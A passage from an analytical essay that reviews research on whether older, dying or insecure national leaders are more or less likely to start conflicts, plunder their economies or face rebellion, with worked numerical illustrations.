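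Bertoli and colleagues found that countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate had barely won. The estimated effect was much larger in presidential democracies where the president's party also controlled the legislature, and in more consolidated democracies. Both differences fit the idea that the leader is the cause, since a leader's character should matter more when the leader has more freedom to act. They would be harder to explain if the main result were an accident of which countries elected older candidates. But each of these estimates is less certain because it uses only part of an already limited set of elections.

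Bertoli and colleagues also give examples from history. In ancient Athens, the young Alcibiades wanted war with Syracuse and the older Nicias opposed it. Emperor Franz Josef of Austria was 23 when he broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the strong advice of the 80-year-old Prince Metternich. Bertoli and colleagues link that mistake to the First World War through Austria's rivalry with Russia in the Balkans. But the emperor was 83 when that war began, and if he had been cautious when young, a writer with the opposite theory could have used him as an example of reckless old age. These stories illustrate the theory, but the close elections are much better evidence for it.

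### Why the two findings disagree

Horowitz and colleagues included dictatorships, while Bertoli and colleagues studied only democracies. That difference doesn't explain why their results conflict, because Horowitz and colleagues found that older leaders started more disputes in democracies too.

A better explanation, which Bertoli and colleagues suggest themselves, is that voters may turn to older candidates when they expect trouble. As an invented example, suppose that a leader's age has no effect on conflict, and that a democracy spends half its time in dangerous periods, with a 10% chance of a dispute each year, and half in calm ones, with a 2% chance. If voters choose an older leader 70% of the time in dangerous periods and 30% of the time in calm ones, older leaders will have disputes in 7.6% of their years in office and younger leaders in 4.4%.

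If older leaders reduced the chance of a dispute by a quarter in both kinds of period, they would still have disputes in 5.7% of their years, compared with 4.4% for younger leaders. A researcher who compared all older leaders with all younger ones would wrongly conclude that age makes leaders more warlike. Comparing close elections would correctly show that older leaders make disputes less likely.

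Some evidence suggests that danger affects the kind of leader people want. *Major study points to evolved psychology behind support for strongmen* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in 25 countries that linked both perceived and actual conflict to a greater preference for dominant leaders. Dominant leaders can be young, but in experiments with photographs, people have preferred leaders with older faces when there was conflict between groups.

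Horowitz and colleagues found the strongest link between leaders' age and conflict in intermediate regimes, where elections often count for less, so voters' choices can't be the whole explanation. Party bosses and generals may also want a veteran in charge when war seems near, though this is a guess. Some of the link in those regimes could also come from their instability or from age itself.

Of the problems with the close-election result, the common complaint that close races are unusual worries me least. A president who won by a few thousand votes may have a weak mandate and a divided country, but a defender of the method could fairly say that this is true whether the older or the younger candidate won, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. Age could still have a different effect after a landslide. Bertoli and colleagues argue that their sample is fairly representative of democracies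 in general and that the result probably holds outside it.

A more serious problem is that the method randomises, at best, which candidate wins, and candidates differ in more than age. Researchers have also used close elections to study the effects of a politician's party or gender. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, the same three researchers who studied age, found in *Is There a War Party?* (2019) that electing a right-wing candidate in a close presidential race increased aggression. They also found that electing a candidate from a challenger party made military disputes much more likely, particularly in the new leader's first year.

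If younger candidates more often come from the challenger party, some of the conflict that follows their victories would be due to the change of party rather than their youth. If older candidates are more often right-wing, the comparison would instead understate how peaceful older leaders are. The younger candidates in close races could also be more warlike than young politicians in general. In a country where many voters distrust inexperience, a 45-year-old who draws level with a 70-year-old must have something else to offer, perhaps a war record or a tough line on a neighbour.

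This matters a great deal if we want to know how the same leader would behave at 70 instead of 45, but it may not matter much to a voter choosing between two candidates, because each candidate's age comes with all their other traits.

Sample size is the other serious concern. National elections are infrequent, few are very close, and fewer still are between candidates of very different ages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher finds 50 such elections, of which the younger candidate won 25 and the older candidate won 25. Ten of the younger winners (40%) and five of the older ones (20%) later have a dispute. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 25 points, so chance alone could explain it. In a sample this small, only very large estimates reach statistical significance, so the significant results that researchers publish will tend to exaggerate the true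 effect, even when the direction is right.

Strange results do get published. *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, rejects a published claim that winning a close election makes American governors live five to ten years longer. The result was statistically significant and had been described as robust, but the post begins its case against it with an appeal to common sense. The finding on leaders' ages is much more believable, because leaders directly influence whether their countries threaten others, and aggression generally declines with age in other parts of life. I am more suspicious of the size of the effect than of its direction.

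### Rebel leaders

Most rebel leaders are not elected in a national vote, so studying them is a way to look at age without the influence of voters. In *Rebel Leader Age and the Outcomes of Civil Wars*, Silverman, Acosta and Huang (2023) used a database of 425 people, all but one of them men, who led rebel organisations between 1980 and 2011. They studied how civil wars ended, not who started them. The table shows the chance of each ending in a given year.

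| Outcome | Leader 35 or under | Leader 36–64 | Leader 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace agreement | 1.64% | 3.72% | 5.44% |
| Government victory | 3.69% | 1.71% | 2.36% |
| Rebel victory | 1.64% | 1.86% | 0.71% |

Young rebel leaders were the most likely to lose, and old ones were the most likely to make peace. Middle-aged leaders won slightly more often than young ones and more than twice as often as old ones. Silverman and colleagues found the same patterns when they controlled for the leader's education and military experience, the rebels' strength, foreign support and other features of the war. The patterns also held in further checks that accounted for how long the leader had been in charge, how long the war had lasted, the age of the country's population, and whether the leader had started the war or inherited it.

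The direction of the model's results is more believable than their exact sizes. The estimated yearly chance of defeat is above 40% for the youngest leaders, and the estimated chance of a peace agreement is above 20% for the oldest. But among all leaders aged 35 or under, the actual rate of defeat was less than 4%. The 40% figure applies to leaders in their teens, of whom there were few, and it probably depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers chose. Rebel victories were rare at every age. They made up 1.5% of leader-years in the database, and at that rate the main model's data would include only about 17 of them.

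In one case study, George Washington, aged 22 and leading the Virginia militia, attacked a small French diplomatic party without provocation, stayed to face a much larger force and had to surrender. In his forties, as commander of the American rebels, he avoided unfavourable battles for much of the war. In another, the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat signed the first Oslo agreement with Israel at 64, the year after he survived a plane crash that reportedly reminded him of his mortality. Silverman and colleagues acknowledge that the Soviet collapse and Arafat's support for Saddam Hussein had also weakened his position. Violence returned in 2000, when he was in his seventies, but they attribute it mainly to younger activists.

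Silverman and colleagues expected old leaders to make peace because they have little time left and care about their legacies. Horowitz and colleagues had used the same two reasons to explain why old leaders start disputes. Both may be right about the leaders they studied. A rebel group is usually weaker than the government, so an old rebel who wants to achieve something before he dies will probably have to sign an agreement. A president with a large army has more choices. But an explanation that fits either result doesn't help much in predicting what a particular old leader will do.

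The youngest leaders in the study were also the most likely to use terrorism. Their predicted chance of using it in a given year was 60%, compared with about 40% for middle-aged and older leaders. This finding bears more directly on who is more aggressive, and it agrees with the close-election result. But rebel armies differ from governments, and a man who leads a rebel army at 22 is hardly typical of young politicians.

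### Democracies and dictatorships

In democracies, close elections are better evidence about the effect of choosing an older leader than the wider association between age and disputes, which also reflects whatever made voters want an older leader. So it is more likely than not that electing the older of two candidates reduces the chance of conflict, at least when they are far apart in age. The reduction may be much smaller than the published estimate, and some of it may come from party or experience. This is consistent with old leaders having been in office for many disputes. A forecaster who knows only that a democracy's leader is 75 might still expect more conflict than usual, because the leader's age may be a sign that the country is in trouble.

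We know much less about dictatorships, because researchers can't compare dictators who narrowly won a fair election with ones who narrowly lost. The reversed pattern that Horowitz and colleagues found in personalist regimes suggests that dictators become more cautious with age. This fits quite well with the finding that, in democracies, age matters more when leaders have more freedom to act, since personalist dictators have more freedom than almost anyone. But a ruler who starts reckless wars at 45 may be dead or in exile by 60, so the ones still ruling at 80 could be those who were cautious all along, not those who became cautious as they aged.

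A natural death would provide a somewhat better test, because illness can replace an old ruler with a younger one at a time that has little to do with foreign affairs. But the successor would also be new to the job, and rivals might challenge him for that reason. We can't yet tell from the evidence whether an 85-year-old dictator is more likely to start a war than he was at 50.

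## Whether remaining lifetime explains the effects of age

An 85-year-old ruler has fewer years left than he had at 50, but he is also probably less aggressive and more experienced, his health is worse, and he has no later career to think about. Any of these differences could make old leaders behave differently from young ones. The cause matters because if the leader learned that he would live to 120, an effect of having few years left should disappear, while an effect of experience or failing memory would remain.

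### Aggression and appetite for risk

If leaders became less aggressive as they aged, they would start fewer conflicts no matter how long they expected to live. Young men commit far more violent crime than older men, but most of the decline happens before middle age, and few people lead a country before 40. Falling aggression may help explain why the youngest rebel leaders were the most likely to use terrorism, but it is much less likely to explain a difference between presidents aged 55 and 75.

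Psychologists have better evidence on willingness to take risks. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) combined 26 samples, covering 187,733 people in 19 countries, from surveys that questioned the same people at least three times. People became less willing to take risks as they aged, both in general and in areas such as driving and money, though the size of the decline varied widely.

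Mata, Josef and Hertwig, in *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe*, found a similar decline in risk-taking with age in the vast majority of 77 countries. People in countries with more hardship, such as high infant mortality, took more risks, and their risk-taking declined less with age. Lives are generally shorter in those countries. Remaining lifetime alone can't easily explain why people with fewer expected years left take more risks when we compare countries but fewer risks when we compare age groups.

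Experiments with gambles show a narrower effect. In *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan*, each age group took fewer risks than the next younger one when players could win but not lose. The decline therefore began among young adults, who had most of their lives ahead of them. Even in these gambles, the correlation with age was only −0.10, so age accounted for about 1% of the variation between people. When players could also lose, older people took very slightly more risks than younger ones, and when they could only lose, age made no difference. Since a leader who starts a war can lose it, these results give little reason to expect an old leader to be more cautious about war.

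These findings are also hard to apply to leaders. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, examined 358 measures of risk preference and found that their stability over time varied with the type of measure and the area of life. A ruler who invests his own money carefully may still be reckless with an army. Anyone who has seized power or fought a national election has also already taken risks that most people avoid. So even if the average 70-year-old is much more cautious than the average 45-year-old, those who reach high office at 70 could be as bold as those who reach it at 45.

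### Patience

*Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards* (Wan, Myerson and colleagues, 2026) found that older people were slightly more patient than younger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if having few years left made people impatient. The researchers asked 596 people in the United States, aged 20 to 80, to choose between a hypothetical sum of up to $30,000 after a delay of up to ten years and a smaller sum at once. They adjusted the smaller sum to find out how much the delayed one was worth to each person.

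The difference did not appear among people over 35 with household incomes above $80,000, the group in the study most like national leaders. Wan and colleagues think that low income makes younger people stressed and therefore impatient, while older people are more emotionally stable and cope better. In a parallel study of 592 people, the value participants put on uncertain rewards rose with age until about 60, but again not among high earners.

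Money is an imperfect test because a 78-year-old can leave it to his children but can't leave them the pleasure of governing. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people automatically stop caring about the next decade once they might not live through it.

### Cognition, experience and careers

Declining cognition would lead to more mistakes, which could look like either recklessness or timidity. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes an earlier review of 29 studies, in which older people took more risks than younger ones in some tasks and fewer in others, depending largely on how much the task required them to learn. They took more, for example, in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players must learn from their wins and losses which decks of cards are bad. An old leader who is slow to notice that a war is going badly might likewise run risks he never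 meant to accept.

Older people may also think about risks differently. According to *Emotion, Aging, and Decision Making*, a research review, older people's risk-taking depends on how good they expect success to feel, while younger people's depends on how bad they expect failure to feel. If rulers are similar, advisers who promise an easy victory would have more influence on old rulers than on young ones, but this is a guess.

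Experience should improve a leader's judgment, as it may have done in the American administrations that got into fewer crises over time. A leader who lived longer would keep gaining experience.

Career prospects also shrink with age. A prime minister who leaves office at 50 can hope for an international post or a comeback, so she has much more reason than one who leaves at 78 to avoid offending people who could help her later. In companies, careers often end long before death, and a chief executive who retires at 65 may live another twenty years. Børsen's *Gamle diktatorer viser os, hvorfor gamle topchefer og politikere kan ende med* (2021), a column by the economist Christian Bjørnskov in a Danish business newspaper, argues that managers and politicians who expect to be replaced lose interest in investments that pay off later. This is his opinion, not a finding about companies. If he is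 right, remaining lifetime can't be the cause, since most of these managers would live to see the results.

### Why a ruler might protect the economy he taxes

Much of the more direct evidence on time horizons concerns how dictators treat their economies. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power will promote growth so that he has more to take later. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* explains that Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit, in contrast to roving bandits, who take what they can and move on.

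Suppose a ruler can either leave the economy alone and collect 30 units of tax a year, or seize everything at once for 150 units and ruin the economy. He gains more by leaving it alone if he expects to rule for more than five years. The old, secure king from the earlier examples could expect to rule for a little over six years and collect about 190 units in tax, so he leaves the economy alone. The insecure 45-year-old president could expect four years and about 120 units, so he seizes everything.

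It follows that a stationary bandit may turn into a roving one as the end of his rule approaches, but this is more convincing if he is about to lose power than if he is about to die. The president can take his 150 units abroad and live on them for decades, while the king may die before he can spend them. Unless the king has heirs to enrich or wants a monument quickly, being close to death makes both plunder and future taxes worth less to him.

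A very long horizon may not be good for the economy either. A ruler who plans for the next forty years might hold back development for fear that a prosperous middle class will eventually demand a share of power.

### Ageing dictators and growth

Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011), in *No Country for Old Men*, turned the argument into a model in which a dictator spreads the economy's resources over his reign. A higher risk of death or removal shortens his horizon and lowers growth. They tested the model on dictators from 116 countries and found that growth fell as a dictator aged. According to Børsen, the economy typically grew one percentage point a year more slowly when the dictator was 70 than when he was 60, which would halve a normal growth rate of 2%.

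Jong-A-Pin and Mierau controlled for fixed differences between dictators, countries and years. So their result can't come simply from old dictators having a different upbringing or ideology from young ones, or from ruling poorer countries.

However, the method can't fully separate ageing from the passage of time. A dictator's age is the current year minus his year of birth, so a model that allows for each dictator's average and each year's average can detect growth falling faster at some ages than at others, but not a decline that continues at the same pace at every age. The risk of death rises faster in old age, as the horizon explanation requires, but health and energy may also fail faster then, and advisers may become more afraid to contradict the ruler.

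Years in office are another possible cause. In *The Dictator Effect*, Papaioannou and van Zanden proposed that dictators become more corrupt the longer they rule, perhaps because their horizon is shrinking, and that this lowers growth and raises inflation. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau report that their result holds after accounting for the dictator's time in office.

Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, also associates older dictators with lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. He found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. The best explanations were that dictators live longer and have become better at keeping power. But if old dictators are often the hardest to remove, their economies may do badly because nobody can challenge them, rather than because they will soon die.

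### When supporters know the leader is dying

Illness is a closer test of remaining lifetime, because it can shorten the expected life of a leader of any age. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, studied how illness affects a leader's support. In their theory, every leader depends on a winning coalition, the people whose backing keeps him in power. He rewards them, and they stay loyal partly because a new leader might replace them with his own people.

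Let h be the chance that the leader lives to the next period, and c the chance that a new leader would keep a given supporter. If the leader always keeps his supporters while he lives, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability h + (1 − h)c. A supporter who defects to a successful challenger keeps his place with probability c. The advantage of loyalty is the difference, h(1 − c).

If a new leader would keep only 10% of the old supporters, loyalty to a leader with a 98% chance of survival raises a supporter's chance of keeping his place by 88 percentage points. If the leader's chance of survival falls to 50%, loyalty raises it by only 45 points. This matters most in dictatorships, where supporters who lose their place also lose large private rewards. In a democracy, more of the benefits are public goods that everyone receives whoever is in power.

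To test the theory, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith coded the cause of death of leaders who had died in office or within ten years of leaving it. They separated chronic illnesses such as cancer, which close supporters would probably notice, from acute ones such as infections. In the year in which a leader died of a chronic illness, his risk of removal by domestic opponents was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. (Leaders who died in office did not count as removed.)

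But leaders who were about to die of something else also had about two and a half times the normal risk, and the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. These leaders' risk should not have risen if nobody could have foreseen their deaths. Some may have been visibly frail, and losing office may have hastened the deaths of others.

The contrast is clearer for removals under the established rules. A leader who would die of a chronic illness the following year had about a 70% higher risk of such a removal, while approaching death from other causes had no clear effect. However, these removals include retirements, so some sick leaders may have chosen to leave office. The estimated effect of chronic illness on coups and revolts was similar in size but just short of statistical significance.

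If illness does weaken loyalty, the risks of death and removal are not independent, contrary to the assumption behind the simple formula for the exit hazard. Suppose a ruler has a 15% yearly chance of death and a 10% chance of removal, so his exit hazard is 23.5%. If his supporters learn that he is ill and his risk of removal rises to 40%, his exit hazard more than doubles to 49%. For the secure king, whose risk of removal was only 1%, quadrupling that risk would raise the exit hazard from about 16% to 18%.

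A sick ruler can try to keep his supporters by rewarding them more generously now. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that growth was about two percentage points higher than under healthy leaders in the year when a leader died of a chronic illness, and about one point higher in the year before. They found no clear change in growth when leaders were close to death from other causes. We would expect lower growth under sick rulers if they plundered the economy, or if illness simply made them incompetent. The higher growth doesn't show that they were governing for the long term, because a spending boom can raise growth this year and leave the next ruler to pay for it.

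Their data also raise doubts about whether growth slows as dictators age. Outside the most democratic systems, growth was almost exactly the same under a leader ten years older, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. The one-point decline reported by Børsen is well outside that range. The two studies made different comparisons, however. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared successive leaders of the same country and included many elected governments, while Jong-A-Pin and Mierau followed individual dictators.

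### When opponents can wait

A ruler's approaching death may encourage his supporters to leave and his opponents to be patient. Magni Berton and Panel (2014) argue in *Elderhood and compliance* that people who dislike a ruler can either rebel or wait for him to go. They can wait for the next election in a democracy, but under a dictator they may have to wait for his death, and rebellion becomes less attractive as that death gets closer. The same reasoning could explain why cardinals, who can't dismiss a pope, choose old men. Popes since 1503 have been 64 on average when elected and have reigned for about ten years.

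Magni Berton and Panel studied 149 countries between 1946 and 2001, where 171 civil conflicts broke out, not counting separatist wars. In dictatorships without a ruling party, junta or royal family, the odds of an outbreak fell by 3% to 5% for each additional year of the leader's age, depending on the statistical model. At 3% a year, the odds under an 80-year-old dictator are about half those under a 59-year-old. A later version of the study, *Alternation through Death* (2018), covered 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and again found less violent rebellion under older dictators, but not under older democratic leaders.

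Old dictators may face fewer rebellions because the dictators who last are those who had weak opponents or learned how to control them. Magni Berton and Panel allowed for years in office, and their result also held when they compared leaders within the same country. Better evidence against this explanation is that leaders' ages made no difference under a junta or a ruling party, where skill at preventing rebellion should also grow with age. Opponents in those regimes have less reason to wait for a leader to die, because an institution can replace the leader sooner.

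The result may seem to conflict with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who found that being ten years older raised a leader's risk of coups and revolts by about 60%. Both findings can be true if they reflect the choices of different people. A general who owes his fortune to the dictator will lose it when the dictator dies, so he has a reason to back a rival early. A rebel in the provinces loses nothing when the dictator dies and can avoid a war by waiting. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also argue that a dying ruler's soldiers may refuse to put down a revolt, which would give rebels a reason to act sooner.

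Opponents' behaviour could also help to explain why personalist dictators seem to get into fewer disputes abroad as they age. If fewer people are preparing to overthrow an old dictator, he has less need of a foreign victory to save himself, even if his appetite for risk hasn't changed.

### Heirs and parties

Bjørnskov argues that monarchies and family firms avoid the ageing problem because the family's horizon stays long even as the leader's shortens. An heir can also keep supporters loyal. In the earlier example, a leader with a 50% chance of survival could offer a supporter only a 55% chance of keeping his place. If everyone believes the heir would keep 80% of the old supporters, that chance rises to 90%.

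When the succession is settled, opponents gain nothing by waiting for a king to die if his son will rule in the same way. Magni Berton and Panel therefore expected a monarch's age to make no difference to the risk of civil war. In one model the risk rose as monarchs aged, perhaps because of fights over the succession, but there were only six outbreaks to study.

Naming an heir is also dangerous, because supporters may shift their loyalty early and the heir may not want to wait. In the year 1000, most European monarchies elected their kings or passed the crown to the ruler's brother. A brother may be nearly as old as the king and unable to wait long, while a young son can expect a long reign even if his father lives another twenty years.

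Mao Zedong's China had no such rule. Liu Shaoqi, one of his intended successors, died in prison, and another, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash, according to a Prospect commentary on strongmen and succession. Given this history, Paul Biya's reluctance to name a vice president is understandable. Not naming one may keep his ministers from gathering around a successor, but it also leaves them less sure what will happen to them when he dies.

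A ruling party can provide continuity without an heir. Its younger members expect to live with the results of today's policy and may be able to restrain an old leader who does not. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found slower growth in personalist dictatorships than in more institutionalised ones, which fits this argument but doesn't test the effect of a leader's age. Parties also help regimes outlive their leaders. According to *When Dictators Die*, a dictator's death in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely creates an opening for a change of regime, so opponents who wait for it may be disappointed.

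### Did age hurry Putin, and will it hurry Xi?

Commentators often say that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 because he was running out of time to secure his place in history, or that Xi Jinping will want to take Taiwan while he still can. These claims are plausible. Putin was 69 when he ordered the full-scale invasion, and he had long described Ukraine as part of Russia's historical lands. Xi has made unification with Taiwan a central national goal. A leader also has more reason to finish a project himself if he can't trust anyone else to finish it. Xi abandoned the term limits and collective leadership that Deng Xiaoping had introduced, and Prospect argues that neither he nor Putin could now guarantee an orderly succession, even by naming a successor.

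Putin's earlier wars are evidence against the claim about him. Russia fought Georgia when he was 55 and prime minister, and he annexed Crimea at 61. By 2022 Ukraine's army was also getting stronger and its ties with the West closer, so a much younger president who had the same aims and expected a quick victory might have attacked in the same month.

We can estimate how much age alone pushes a ruler to act now. Suppose a ruler of 69 has a 3% chance of dying in the next year, wants a single prize, and doesn't care when he wins it. If his chance of success is 50% now, he should wait a year if it will then be above 51.5%, since 0.97 × 51.5% is about 50%. A ruler of 50 with a 0.4% chance of dying should wait if it will be above 50.2%. Both would attack now if the odds were getting worse, and they would choose differently only if a year's delay improved the odds by a small amount, between about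 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points.

Age matters much more over a longer delay. If his risk of death stays at 3% a year, the older ruler has a 74% chance of surviving ten years, so he should wait only if his chance of success will rise to at least 68%. The younger ruler needs only about 52%. A Chinese leader in his seventies could therefore reject a plan that would be ready in the late 2030s, even if it were much more likely to succeed than any plan available now. But Xi also has a reputation to lose, and a failed invasion near the end of his life would leave him no time to recover it.

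These stories are weak evidence because they fit any outcome. If Putin had left Ukraine alone, commentators could have said that age had made him cautious, and they can say the same of Xi if he never attacks Taiwan. Better evidence would be a record of a leader rejecting a plan with a greater chance of success because he might not live to see it, or moving his plans forward after bad news from his doctors. Speeches about history are much weaker evidence, because young leaders give them too.

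### Which findings isolate remaining lifetime

A clean test would change only a leader's remaining years. For example, it might compare two similar rulers, one of whom privately learns that he has an illness that will kill him in five years but won't affect his mind. None of these studies comes that close to a clean test. Research on risk and patience in the general population doesn't isolate remaining lifetime at all, because nearly everything else about people changes as they age.

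The study of ageing dictators and growth comes closer to isolating the effect of remaining lifetime because it follows the same rulers over time, but failing health or a stagnant government could also explain its results. Chronic illness is a better test because it can strike at any age. However, the illness study mainly shows how supporters react to a leader's expected death, and a sick leader may be generous to keep their support rather than because of what he wants for the future. The civil war study has the most convincing comparison between regimes, but it is about leaders' opponents.

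The best evidence that remaining lifetime matters concerns the people around a leader, who have good reason to care when he will die. There is much less evidence that a leader's own choices change because he has fewer years left. A dictator who gained twenty years of healthy life might keep making the same decisions, while his supporters became more loyal and his opponents lost their main reason to wait.

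## Leaders who expect to lose office

A leader who expects to lose office may be able to keep it by winning a war. Starting a conflict for this reason is called diversionary war, and the usual example is Argentina in 1982. General Leopoldo Galtieri's military government faced an economic crisis and large protests when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April. Crowds in Buenos Aires cheered the invasion, but Britain retook the islands in June. Galtieri lost office within days, and a military court later sentenced him to prison for mishandling the war.

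The junta's insecurity may not explain Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falklands. The navy had started planning the landing before the largest protest, Argentina had claimed the islands for well over a century, and the generals did not expect Britain to fight for them. A secure government with the same expectations might have invaded too. Testing whether insecurity leads to conflict requires comparing many leaders, including insecure ones who stayed at peace. In the main studies that do this, insecure leaders as a group started fewer international crises than secure ones. The exception may be leaders who expect their rivals to overthrow them by force.

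### Why a doomed leader might fight

*Peace through Insecurity* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2003) describes three common explanations of diversionary war, including two that depend on the public reacting in a certain way. A leader may use a war to blame a foreign enemy for his own failures. A foreign threat may also make people more conscious of their nationality and more willing to support whoever is in charge, which is known as rallying around the flag.

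The third explanation is gambling for resurrection, the usual name for what earlier sections called gambling for survival. Downs and Rocke helped develop it in 1994, and it requires only that victory makes a leader's job safer. A leader with three months left in office can lose at most three months of power, however much a lost war harms his country. If victory would bring him several more years, even a small chance of it may be worth taking.

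The same reasoning applies to a leader who is already losing a war. Suppose the country would lose 10 units by settling now, and voters would remove the president for agreeing to it. If he fights on, he has a 10% chance of a victory worth 20 units and a 90% chance of a worse defeat in which the country loses 30. For the country, fighting on is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 30, or −25, so settling is better. But the president loses his job if he settles or is defeated, so he can keep it only by fighting on and winning. If he cares only about keeping his job, he will continue the war as long as there is any chance of victory.

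The voters helped create this problem by punishing failure. If they promised to keep a president who cut the country's losses, he would settle. But this promise would also make it safer for him to start a foolish war, because he could back out without losing his job. Voters who knew everything the president knew could punish bad decisions and forgive bad luck. Real voters usually see only the result, so the threat of removal that discourages a leader from starting a risky war also encourages him to prolong a war that is going badly. If voters are certain to remove him anyway, perhaps because of a recession, the threat doesn't even discourage him from starting one.

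### When punishment follows the fall

Leaders can suffer worse than losing office. In Goemans and colleagues' records, exile, prison or death followed 81% of irregular exits from office, compared with 7% of regular ones.

In the earlier example, a leader could expect 1.85 years in office if he didn't gamble and 7.14 if he gambled and succeeded, so he would accept a gamble with at least a 26% chance of success. Suppose he would go to prison only if the gamble failed, and that prison would be as bad for him as losing five years of office. Failure is then worth −5 years instead of 0, and his threshold rises to (1.85 + 5) / (7.14 + 5), or 56%.

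If only a successful gamble will keep him out of prison, doing nothing is worth 1.85 − 5, or −3.15. His threshold is then (−3.15 + 5) / (7.14 + 5), or 15%. The threat of prison makes him much more cautious if he can avoid it by doing nothing, but bolder if he can't.

Most leaders are probably somewhere in between. If a leader's chance of prison without a gamble is q, the threshold is (6.85 − 5q) / 12.14. When q is 74%, the threshold is 26%, the same as with no punishment, because a gamble that fails 74% of the time doesn't change his chance of going to prison. If q is higher, the threat of prison makes him more willing to gamble, and if q is lower, it makes him less willing. A more severe punishment strengthens both effects but doesn't move the 74% dividing line.

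An elected leader who expects an ordinary retirement is far below this line, while a dictator who is sure that a coup is coming, and who faces the 81% rate in the historical records, is slightly above it. The two might therefore react to insecurity in opposite ways. Researchers who measure insecurity with a single figure for the risk of losing office put both leaders in the same group.

### What insecure leaders did

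Chiozza and Goemans's 2003 study used such a figure. Of 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, they had enough information to analyse 1,364, over 7,776 leader-years. A leader-year is one leader's time in office during one calendar year. The United States has two for 1953, because Dwight Eisenhower replaced Harry Truman that January. Eisenhower then decided to initiate a crisis with Guatemala that same year. Data organised by country would show only that the United States changed president and initiated a crisis in the same year, so a researcher might attribute the crisis to Truman's insecure hold on office.

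Conflict and a leader's insecurity in office can cause each other, so Chiozza and Goemans used a two-stage method to separate the effects. They first estimated each leader's risk of losing office and of starting a crisis from factors such as regime type, economic growth, the leader's age and how long leaders in that country usually lasted. They then tested whether the estimated risk of losing office helped explain which leaders started crises, and whether the estimated risk of a crisis helped explain which leaders lost office.

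To separate the effects, the researchers needed factors that directly affect one outcome but not the other. They assumed, for instance, that a country's number of land borders affects its chance of a crisis but not its leader's hold on power.

The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would start a crisis in a given year. Regimes in turmoil are those in transition or without a working central authority.

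| Regime | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed regime | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Regime in turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

In every kind of regime, the most secure leaders were about three times as likely to initiate a crisis as the least secure. Diversionary war theory predicts the opposite. The result also conflicts with *The Politics of Diversion*, which found that short time horizons made leaders aggressive.

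The result may also help explain why democracies start fewer crises. Before adjusting for the risk of losing office, Chiozza and Goemans found that a democratic leader had a 0.7% chance of starting a crisis each year, compared with 1.4% for an autocrat. The difference disappeared when they adjusted for that risk. They concluded that democratic leaders are more peaceful largely because they are more likely to lose their jobs.

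Economic growth made leaders more secure, which made crises more likely. There was weaker evidence that, among equally secure leaders, growth made crises less likely. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a researcher who used a recession as a sign of insecurity and simply counted the crises that followed could miss both.

One explanation for insecure leaders' caution, which Chiozza and Goemans take from Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, is that a leader needs broad support to survive a defeat, so weak leaders avoid the risk. But the 2003 estimates don't support this very well, because leaders appeared no more likely to lose office after a defeat than at peace. An autocrat's yearly chance of losing office was 6.8% at peace, 2.9% after a victory and 5.8% after a defeat. For a democratic leader, it was 16.8% at peace, 8.6% after a victory and 14.9% after a defeat. If these figures were right,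 an insecure leader would have a lot to gain from a conflict and almost nothing to lose, so it would be strange for him to avoid one.

There was also no sign that people rallied behind their leaders during crises. Leaders whose circumstances made a crisis more likely had a higher risk of losing office.

### Two doubts about the 2003 result

Part of the negative relationship may come from how Chiozza and Goemans estimated the risk of losing office. They based the estimate partly on the outcome of any recent conflict, and leaders who had won or drawn had a lower estimated risk. Many conflicts started and ended in the same year, so a leader who started a crisis in March and won it in June could appear secure that year partly because he had won. This would make secure leaders look especially likely to start crises.

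Chiozza and Goemans ran a version of the model that allowed conflict outcomes to be directly related to crisis initiation. The coefficient on the risk of losing office shrank from −0.330 to −0.165 but remained statistically significant, so this direct relationship probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the true effect may be much smaller than the threefold difference in the table.

The other doubt concerns Chiozza and Goemans's assumption that a leader's age affects his risk of losing office but has no direct effect on whether he starts a crisis. They knew of no theory that predicted a direct effect, but later research makes the assumption hard to accept. Older leaders in the study were more likely to lose office, so any direct effect of age on conflict would distort the estimated effect of insecurity. If age makes leaders more aggressive, as Horowitz and colleagues thought, the study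 understates how cautious insecure leaders are. If age makes them more peaceful, as the evidence from close elections suggests, some of the caution that Chiozza and Goemans attributed to insecurity is due to age.

### Why rivals may leave insecure leaders alone

Whether an insecure leader gets into a conflict also depends on other governments. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting, so war has an expected value of 40 to either side. Both should therefore prefer, or at least accept, any peaceful split that gives the first state between 40 and 60.

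Now suppose the first state's leader would personally gain 15 units from a war, because it might save his job. He will refuse any share below 55, so the range of possible agreements shrinks to between 55 and 60. If his private gain is 25, he will demand at least 65, and no agreement is possible. A rival who knows this has good reason not to start a dispute with him, since the rival would have to either concede more to keep the peace or go to war.

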